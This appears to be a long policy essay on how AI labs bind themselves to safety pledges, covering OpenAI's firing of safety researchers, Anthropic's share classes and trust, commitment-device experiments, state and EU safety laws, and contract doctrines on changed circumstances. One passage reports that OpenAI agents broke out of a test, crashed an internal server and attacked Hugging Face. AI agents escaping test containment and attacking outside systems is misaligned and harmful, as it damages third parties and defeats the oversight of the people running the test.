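On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The researchers dispute that and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He adds that talking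 to METR was his job. The three also fear that the company's messages about the firings have discouraged others from disagreeing openly. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three disclosed. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings could weaken its pledges. Outside testing works better when staff feel free to talk to the testers, and some staff may now be more careful about what they say.

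Resignations on principle also change who is left. The day before the firings, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If people follow his advice, the labs will lose the employees most likely to object when a pledge weakens. He could still be right, because those who leave can speak more freely and stop contributing to work they consider dangerous. Stokel-Walker notes a move in the other direction, with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. A handful of moves either way is weak evidence about companies with thousands of staff.

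### How Anthropic tried to fix who decides

Anthropic designed its governance partly to stop shareholders from taking over its decisions. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for about $94 billion. According to the prospectus, the buyers got very little control.

| Who | What they decide | Main limits |
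|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Has no role in daily management or strategy |
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | Cast 50.1 percent of general votes, which settles the other three seats | Have to agree among themselves |
| Other employees, through Class E shares | Vote on a few specified matters | Have no general vote |
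| The public, through Class A shares | Cast the other 49.9 percent | Can't outvote the founders |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, through Class N shares | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | |

The founders' majority is new. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the August report in The Information that revealed the plan, noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Under the earlier arrangement, described by the pseudonymous loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust already elected four directors, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, a class usually issued to investors, elected the seventh. The founders now control the investors' seat too. They keep their majority when Anthropic issues more stock, and would keep it even if they gave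 away 98 percent of their shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

So the listing didn't give investors the votes, though listings often do. Investors can still sell their shares, and executives and staff who own stock will notice if the price falls.

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but it can appoint and remove only three of them entirely on its own authority. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the exception for the fourth. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. Stock exchange rules would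 normally require independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

The trust had also left one of its own board seats empty. Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. For at least five months, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of the other two directors it hadn't chosen.

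The trust's members also change. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Of the five that Anthropic named in September 2023, who included Christiano, only the chair, Neil Shah, still served in October 2026. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks good for governing a company but not for AI safety. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trust's independence.

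Press accounts differ on how much the trust can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies it any authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final word on releasing a dangerous model.

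The founders' power will end if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, says this could take five years or thirty. If each founder had a one in ten chance of leaving every year, it would take roughly a decade on average. They could lose control of a particular vote sooner, because if no majority of them agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. For example, if four founders remained and split two against two, the public shareholders would decide.

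After that, the trust would be the strongest body, since its share has no expiry date. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a change in who elects directors would take longer to affect the whole board. If the trust also lost its share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but experts told the Associated Press that these terms leave Anthropic wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

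### Why the same people may still break the pledge

Keeping the founders in charge protects a pledge only if the founders still want to honor it. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic when it promised in 2023 to pause and when it dropped that promise in 2026, and all seven founders were still with the company. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive both when it capped investors' profits and when it removed the cap. He was also in charge when it promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment and, by Kahn's account, didn't deliver it. Sundar Pichai ran Google when it adopted its weapons pledge and when it abandoned it.

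A new chief executive therefore explains none of these reversals. New directors may explain part of the profit cap's removal, since Altman and Adam D'Angelo were the only members of OpenAI's 2019 board still on it by 2025. The four cases show that a lab can weaken its pledges without replacing its leader, but they are few, and all come from labs whose leaders have lasted unusually long.

Keeping a founder in charge has some value, because she knows what she meant by the pledge and critics can ask her why she changed her mind. A successor can truthfully say that she never promised anything. But a founder whose staff trust her may also find it easier to persuade them that the old promise was a mistake.

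Parfit's nobleman feared what he himself would do in middle age, so knowing that he would still own the estates would not have made him feel safe. He gave his wife a veto and told her exactly what to refuse. Anthropic's disinterested trustees are good candidates for the wife's role, but they have no such veto over changes to the company's safety policy.

Anthropic could give the trust a veto over weakening one named pledge, and ask each new trustee to promise to use it. The trustees' job would be harder than the wife's, because she only had to refuse. If the founders asked to be released from the pledge in 2030, the trustees would have to judge whether the founders had learned something about AI since making it or simply had more to lose.

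## Choosing a device that binds

A veto for trustees is one of many devices a lab could use to hold itself to a pledge. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson divide such devices into hard and soft. A hard commitment carries a material or legal penalty, such as a forfeited deposit. A soft one relies on embarrassment, reputation or conscience, as when someone tells her friends she is quitting smoking. Most of the evidence on how well either kind works comes from experiments with savers, smokers and gym members.

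### Savers, smokers and gym members

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their money until a date or balance the client had picked, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among all 710 clients offered the account than in the control group.

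Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a harsher device on Filipino smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11 percent signed up, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. The difference persisted in surprise tests at a year. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, it raised the pass rate of those who accepted by about 27 points.

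Few people accept devices this strict. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2015 trial with 2,538 CVS Caremark employees and their friends and relatives. They offered some smokers about $800 for quitting. Others could get the same total, but had to deposit $150 of it themselves and would lose that money if they failed. Ninety percent of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with 14 percent of those offered the deposit. After six months, 15.7 percent of those offered the reward had quit, compared with 10.2 percent of those offered the deposit and 6 percent of those offered only the usual help. Yet among people who would have accepted either offer, the quit rate was about 13 percentage points higher with the deposit than with the reward.

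Caitlin Notley and colleagues pooled trials of such incentives in a Cochrane review, *Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (2019). They found that people offered incentives were about one and a half times as likely to have quit six months or more later as those who weren't. They found no clear difference between trials that used deposits and trials that didn't, but those trials differed in many other ways, so Halpern's direct comparison is better evidence about deposits.

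In *Loose Knots* (2025), Karlan and Leigh Linden found a similar pattern in Ugandan primary schools. Pupils in some schools could spend their savings only on school supplies. Pupils in others got their savings back in cash, which was meant for supplies but could be spent on anything. The looser account attracted more savings. Combined with an outreach program for parents, it also increased spending on supplies and raised test scores by 0.14 standard deviations, while the strict account had no detectable effect.

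People also choose devices that are too weak to bind them. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let Filipino savers pick both a schedule of deposits and the penalty for missing it. Savings rose a good deal on average, but 55 percent of the savers defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that many of them knew they had a bias but underestimated it, like the founder in the year-by-year example who attached a penalty of 5 when she needed one above 23. People who seemed to understand their bias well were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did.

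People who ask for a commitment device may not understand their own self-control problems. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and her co-authors studied demand for such devices among 1,248 gym members. Many accepted a contract that penalized them for going to the gym too little, and about half of them also accepted one that penalized them for going too much. Hardly anyone could need both, so some of them were probably confused or agreeable. Demand for the contracts had little to do with how present-biased people were, or thought they were, and it fell when the researchers made people more aware of their bias. The researchers estimate that the contracts left participants worse off overall, even though they exercised more.

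### Leaving some room to move

A strict device does the most harm when circumstances change. A saver can't use a locked account to pay a hospital bill. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos asked how much freedom a person should leave herself if she expects both to be tempted to spend and to learn something nobody else can check, such as how badly she needs the money. They proved that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under fairly mild conditions, that minimum is the only rule she needs, and she can choose freely above it.

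The same reasoning applies to a lab that decides each year how long to test its new model. Suppose *t* weeks of testing bring a benefit of 100 × ln(*t*), so each extra week helps less than the one before. Each week costs *c* in lost sales. Only the lab will know *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 5 to 20. The founder would choose 100/*c* weeks. A lab with a β of 0.6 gives the benefit only 60 percent of its weight when it decides, so it chooses 60/*c* weeks.

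| Cost per week | Weeks the founder wants | Weeks the lab chooses | Weeks with a seven-week minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Seven weeks is the best minimum here. It binds whenever a week costs more than about 8.6. The average cost in those years is about 14.3, and at that cost the founder would want exactly seven weeks. In the most expensive years she gets a little more testing than she wants, but that is better than the three weeks the lab would have chosen. The outcome is worth an average of 104 to her if the lab chooses freely, 108 if it must test for exactly eight weeks every year (the best fixed number), 110 with the seven-week minimum, and 115 if the lab always does what she wants.

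The more present-biased the lab is, the less freedom it should have. If β is 0.9, the best minimum falls to five and a half weeks and rarely binds. If β is 0.4, it rises to eight weeks and binds every year, so a fixed rule would work just as well.

Amador and his co-authors point out that the model also covers costs that fall on other people. The 60 percent could be the share of the benefit that goes to the lab, with the rest going to the public. The public would then want the same seven-week minimum even if nobody at the lab was present-biased. This interpretation is helpful because the evidence for present bias in companies is weak, and there is much stronger evidence that they neglect other people's losses.

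The argument assumes that outsiders can't check the lab's costs. If they could, an exception for unusually expensive years would be better than a flat minimum.

### How much of this applies to a lab

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI labs. The effect of a locked account on Filipino savers, for example, doesn't predict how a deposit would affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the experiments, a bank or a researcher held the money and had no interest in giving it back early, whereas labs usually write, interpret and enforce their own pledges. Labs also have lawyers and forecasters, so they should be better than John's savers at working out how large a penalty they need and at finding a way around it.

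The finding that people avoid strict devices probably carries over to labs, because it doesn't depend on psychology. Anyone who is free to refuse will refuse terms that look too demanding. Labs can therefore be expected to make mostly soft commitments, or to make hard ones that require little of them. Carrera's results are also a reason not to take a lab's willingness to make pledges as a sign that it knows where it is likely to fail.

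The welfare argument is different for labs, because a lab that skips a test may hurt other people, while a saver who signs a bad contract mainly hurts herself. The public can therefore reasonably want a device that the lab would find too strict, and a legislature can impose one without the lab's agreement.

### Eight devices, from weakest to strongest

The ranking below depends most on who can edit the terms, because a lab that can rewrite its pledge never has to face the penalty for breaking it.

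| Device | Who enforces it | What a breach costs the lab | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The press, staff and customers | Embarrassment | The lab, at any time |
| Published framework | The same people, with a clearer text to cite | Embarrassment | The lab, usually with an explanation |
| Board policy | The board | Arguments inside the company | The board |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A lawsuit | The board and shareholders together |
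| Trust | Trustees | Directors may lose their seats | Depends on the trust's terms |
| Contract | The other party, in court | Damages, or a lost customer | Both parties together |
| Agreement with a state official | The official, in court | A court order and bad publicity | The lab and the official together |
| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | Fines, sometimes a ban on sales | The legislature |

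The order is only rough. A contract with a customer who would lose a lot of money from a breach may bind a lab better than a statute with a small fine. A trust's strength depends on its powers, and Anthropic's trust can choose directors but can't veto changes to the company's safety policy.

A corporate charter, meaning the certificate of incorporation filed with a state, is a weaker commitment than it looks. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Anthropic's charter, which commits the company to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A company can defend almost any decision under wording that broad. The public also can't sue to enforce the commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and Delaware lets shareholders challenge how directors balance profit and public purpose only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares,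 or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

Despite its name, OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles on a website, and it belongs nearer the top of the table than the middle.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, so they were able to ask for something in return. They got 20 concessions, most of them the same in both states. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the main ones:

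- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' money.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
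- The company reports publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff are available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.

OpenAI's agreement with California's Attorney General ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a superior court in San Francisco settles disputes. This improves on a published policy because OpenAI can't release itself. The Attorney General also gains nothing from a faster product launch, so OpenAI would find it hard to induce him to end the agreement. But he is an elected official, and a successor with other priorities could agree to end it without anyone else's approval.

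The agreement gives the state weak remedies. It doesn't specify what OpenAI would pay for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge both that OpenAI had broken a term and that the breach warranted a remedy. The nonprofit need only give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to some of the most important changes: a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in the rights of its special shares. The Attorney General has no stated veto over any of these and would have to go to court to stop them. The nonprofit's board may also decide for itself to give up the special shares.

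OpenAI's nonprofit board would be easier to trust if it were more separate from the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics of the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit's right to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold could lead the people who are supposed to slow releases to favor speed. The coalition also argues that OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it isn't legally binding, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

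In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on the 20 terms. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more. It judged three potentially broken: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. One of those four required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment that month met it about six weeks before the deadline.

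Anyone can check whether OpenAI's headquarters are still in California, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell what its directors were thinking about when they approved a test. The coalition is therefore most confident about the least important terms, and its doubts about the mission-only rule are largely inferences from what went wrong.

The best evidence that the agreement has some force comes from Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Without details of the models or the length of the delays, it is hard to know how much OpenAI gave up.

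The evidence against comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, after which the agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier problems. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that they have dedicated staff. The committee is best known for its power over releases, but these decisions concerned tests of unreleased models. The agreement also gives it approval over safety and security more generally, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it interprets that phrase.

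California sued OpenAI over the hacks on November 16 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigation. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the 2025 agreement. Those laws provide for penalties and court orders, so they may simply be easier to use. The suit suggests that the attorney general, to whom OpenAI made its promises, is willing to take the company to court. This makes the agreement more credible, even though no judge has yet had to apply it.

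The suit could also give some force to the weakest device in the table. California alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control. If a court agrees, a lab can face legal risk for publicly making false claims about its own practices. But the ruling wouldn't stop a lab from openly withdrawing a promise about the future.

### What the new safety laws bind a lab to

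California's SB 53 is the first American state law to turn labs' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards.

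Under SB 53, a lab that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Suppose a lab's framework promises four weeks of testing. If the lab releases a model after one week, it has broken the law. If it first changes the promise to one week, and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, it seems to have complied, although the public may learn of the change only after the model is on sale. SB 53 therefore requires a lab to follow its current framework and disclose material changes, but doesn't set a minimum for what the framework must promise.

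Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. For the lab whose month of testing cost $10 million in sales, that equals the sales lost in about three days of delay. If the month cost $1 billion, it equals about 43 minutes. The state could try to fine a lab for many violations, and a finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules might worry customers and investors far more than the fine. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report violations, which makes a breach harder to hide.

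The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was partly about a sentence OpenAI itself had written, which left unclear whether those safeguards applied to any model with high hacking ability or only to one that could also work alone for long periods.

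A lab can also respond to such a law by promising less in the document the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect as the company's own policy. In the older document, OpenAI says it will stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and will work with outside testers. The newer one omits the promise to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy. Lawyers would advise almost any company to do the same, so this needn't be a sign of bad faith. Still, it resembles the smokers' response to deposits, because the more binding commitment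 covers less.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule as California's law and the same requirement that labs comply with their own frameworks, and it rules out private lawsuits. It is stricter in places, requiring labs to describe their frameworks "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a state office that can write further rules. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

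One lab can't easily change a statute on its own, but lawmakers can weaken it before it takes effect, as they did in New York. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. The final version dropped that rule and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

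The European Union goes further than either state. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, and a lab can't remove that duty by editing its own policy. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Labs that sign it write a safety framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and agree not to proceed with a model that fails those criteria. They must send the EU's AI Office any changes to the framework within five business days.

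| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lab follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Is there a floor the lab can't lower? | No | No | Partly: it must reduce systemic risks, but proposes its own limits |
| What must it do to weaken the framework? | Publish the change and a reason within 30 days | The same | Explain the change to the AI Office, which can object |
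| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale. But it gained these powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. The European minimum standard is also vague, since the lab proposes what counts as acceptable and the Commission must show that the lab is wrong.

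OpenAI has changed its attitude to these laws. OpenAI (2025) asked California to count a lab as compliant if it signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, after the Hugging Face hack, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have learned something from the hack, or expected tougher rules anyway and wanted a say in them. It also has a competitive reason to prefer a law to a pledge, because a law binds its rivals too.

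California has since begun to address the problem of labs checking themselves. In September 2026 it passed two laws on independent auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and the other bars unregistered auditors from doing this work starting in 2029. Auditors can show whether a lab is following its framework, but they don't make a weak framework stronger.

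The state's next proposals would bind the labs. A November report, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These recommendations are not yet law, but they come closest to the minimum that Amador and his co-authors favor, which leaves labs free to do more but not less. Whoever writes the standards will have to choose the equivalent of the seven weeks. To do that, they will have to estimate how much of the benefit of safety the labs ignore and how much the labs' costs vary, and much of that information will have to come from the labs.

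## Deciding whether changed circumstances excuse a broken pledge

Circumstances may change within a few years of setting a minimum standard for labs. Judges have long dealt with this problem in contracts, treaties and gifts to charity. They presume that a promise holds even when it turns out badly for the person who made it, and they allow exceptions only for certain kinds of event. Lawyers call the rules for these exceptions changed-circumstances doctrines.

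Most lab pledges aren't contracts, so a court would rarely apply these doctrines to them. The doctrines are still a useful standard for judging the pledges, because judges developed them in disputes where both sides had plausible stories and money at stake.

### When the basis of a promise disappears

In May 1861, concert promoters agreed to rent the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for four days, at £100 a day. The hall burned down before the first concert, and the promoters sued the owners for what they had spent on advertising and preparations. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), the Court of Queen's Bench ruled against them.

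Justice Blackburn began with the rule that someone who promises outright to do a lawful thing must do it or pay damages, even if an accident makes it unexpectedly burdensome or impossible. But he held that some promises carry an unstated condition. If both sides knew from the start that the promise depended on a particular thing continuing to exist, its destruction releases them both, because people making such a promise would generally agree to that condition if anyone raised it. This applies only if the promisor was not at fault. Blackburn cited an old case in which a ferryman had to pay for a drowned horse because he had overloaded the boat.

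Forty years later, in *Krell v Henry* (1903), England's Court of Appeal extended the rule to a case in which the property was undamaged. C. S. Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use Paul Krell's flat on Pall Mall for two days in June 1902, when the King's coronation processions were due to pass. The King fell ill, the processions didn't take place on those days, and Henry refused to pay the £50 he still owed. He could still have used the flat, and the letters that made up the contract never mentioned the coronation. The court excused him from paying because both men had treated the processions as the foundation of the deal.

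Lord Justice Vaughan Williams contrasted Henry with a man who hires a cab at a high price to take him to Epsom on Derby day. If the race is called off, the contract still binds him, because the race is only his reason for hiring a cab and any other cab would do as well. Lord Justice Romer did not dissent, but he wondered whether Henry had taken the risk that the processions might not happen.

### When keeping a promise only costs more

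A lab can nearly always keep its pledge if it is willing to give up enough, so it usually complains that it would have to give up too much. American sales law deals with this kind of complaint in section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted with variations. New York's version, published by the New York State Senate as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, excuses a seller if an event has made delivery "impracticable" and the contract rested on a basic assumption that the event wouldn't happen.

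The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version, keep this excuse narrow. Higher cost alone isn't enough, and neither is a rise or collapse in the market, because a fixed price exists to cover that risk. A war or embargo that cuts off supplies may be enough, unless it was foreseeable enough at signing to be an ordinary business risk. Sellers lose the excuse if they helped cause the government order that interferes with delivery. The statutory text quoted in *UCC Section 2-615* still requires an excused seller to deliver whatever it can and to warn the buyer "seasonably".

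In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974), a dairy that had promised milk to a school district at a fixed price tried this excuse after the price of raw milk rose by 23 percent. According to LexPlug's *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District*, a case summary, the New York Supreme Court held that an experienced business could have foreseen such a rise and asked for a clause allowing higher prices. The court also cited earlier rulings that economic hardship alone is no excuse, even if the government caused it. However, it quoted a California case that released some builders from a promise to take gravel from a certain piece of land, where most of the gravel was under water and would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount to extract.

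The hardship rules in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6*, part of a set of model principles for international contracts, are more generous. Hardship means that events have fundamentally altered the balance of a contract, by making it much more expensive for one side to perform or much less valuable for the other to receive. The disadvantaged party must also show four things:

- The events happened, or it learned of them, after it signed.
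- It could not reasonably have taken them into account.
- They were beyond its control.
- It had not assumed the risk.

Two of UNIDROIT's examples suit AI labs well. In the first, a company agrees to supply oil at a fixed price for five years despite acute political tension in the region, and a war then sends prices soaring. The company can't plead hardship, because the rise was foreseeable. In the second, a contract sets its price in a currency that is already slowly losing value, and a month later a political crisis cuts the currency's value by 80 percent. This counts as hardship, because nobody could have foreseen that the decline would accelerate so suddenly.

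By this standard, the founder in the year-by-year example has no excuse in year 6. The test costs 32 times what it cost in year 1, but its cost was already doubling every year when she signed. If it had jumped from 20 in year 3 to 160 in year 4, she would have a much better case.

A party that proves hardship must still ask promptly for new terms, give its reasons and normally keep performing while the two sides talk. If they fail to agree, a court may adjust the contract or end it.

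The leading case is *Scafom International BV v. Lorraine Tubes S.A.S* (2009), in which the Belgian Supreme Court relied on UNIDROIT's principles. The price of steel rose by 70 percent after a French company agreed to supply steel tubes to a Dutch one. The seller asked for about 48 percent more, on average, and the buyer refused any increase. The court upheld a ruling that the buyer had to renegotiate, which left the buyer owing €450,000 in damages. This is the best precedent for a promisor whose only problem is cost. But the ruling gave the seller a right to renegotiate with a buyer who could object, and a lab that rewrites its own policy has no counterparty to negotiate with.

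### Treaties, mergers and charitable gifts

In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later stopped work, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end in six days. It argued that socialism had collapsed in both countries, that the dams no longer made economic sense, and that people now understood the environmental damage better.

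In the 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances justified ending its treaty. The court applied article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw over a fundamental change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were "an essential basis" of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that results from its own breach.

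The court found that the treaty was about energy, flood control and shipping, so the political system was not its essential basis. Profits might have fallen, but not by enough to transform the two countries' duties. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty let the countries adjust their plans as they learned more. The court also noted that Hungary had failed to build most of its own share. Even a genuine emergency would only have suspended Hungary's duties under the treaty until the emergency passed.

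Companies that agree to merge often specify in advance what would release them from the deal. In 2017 the German company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.75 billion, unless Akorn suffered a "material adverse effect". *Akorn, Inc., v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, explains that under the contract Fresenius bore the risks that came from the economy, the industry or war, while Akorn bore those of its own business.

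Unexpected competition then hit some of Akorn's main products, and the company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization fell by 86 percent. In October 2018, a Delaware court released Fresenius from the merger, partly because the slump had lasted a year and showed no sign of ending. The court also found serious failures in Akorn's compliance with drug regulations. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger wrote in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018) that it thought this was the first time a Delaware court had let a buyer out of a merger on such grounds. The Supreme Court of Delaware affirmed the decision that December.

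In Akorn, the court released the buyer from the deal because the company it had agreed to buy had lost business to competitors. A lab that says its rivals have become too strong is in the position of that company, not the buyer, so Akorn doesn't support excusing the lab from its pledge.

Charitable gifts are subject to a doctrine called cy près, from the French for "as near as possible". Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Cy pres*, a court may redirect a charitable trust if its purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful, but the court must carry out the donor's intention "as nearly as possible". The North Carolina General Assembly's *Cy pres* lets the state's attorney general, among others, ask for such a change, but the trustees can't make it themselves. LawShelf's *Modification of Charitable Trusts* points out that finding a better use for the money isn't enough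 to justify a change.

The best-known case involves a gift that grew much larger than anyone expected. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation managing the gift wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, where it would do more good, but a California court refused to allow this in 1986.

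Courts have become somewhat more flexible since then. Lopez's *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* describes a 2000 model statute as the most important change to this power since the nineteenth century. LexPlug's *In Re Elizabeth J.K.L. Lucas Charitable Gift* describes a case in which a Hawaii court was willing to change a gift even though the donor had named an alternative use, because the alternative had become impracticable too.

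### Five questions for a promisor who wants out

These doctrines come from different fields and don't always agree, but they ask much the same things.

- **Could the promisor have foreseen the event?** The dairy could have expected milk prices to rise. Nobody renting out a music hall plans for it to burn down within weeks.
- **Did the promisor help cause it?** The ferryman overloaded his boat, and Hungary stopped building its share of the dams.
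- **Who took the risk?** Sometimes the promise itself answers this. In another of UNIDROIT's examples, an insurer that covers war risks can't charge more because three wars break out at once. If the promise is silent, Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued in 1977, the risk should fall on whoever could have prevented the loss or insured against it more cheaply. For a lab's costs, that is nearly always the lab.
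- **Has the promise become impossible, or only dearer?** Dearer is rarely enough, although Scafom shows that a large and sudden increase can justify new terms.
- **Did the promisor depart from it as little as possible?** An excused seller delivers what it can, and a court that redirects a gift stays close to what the donor wanted.

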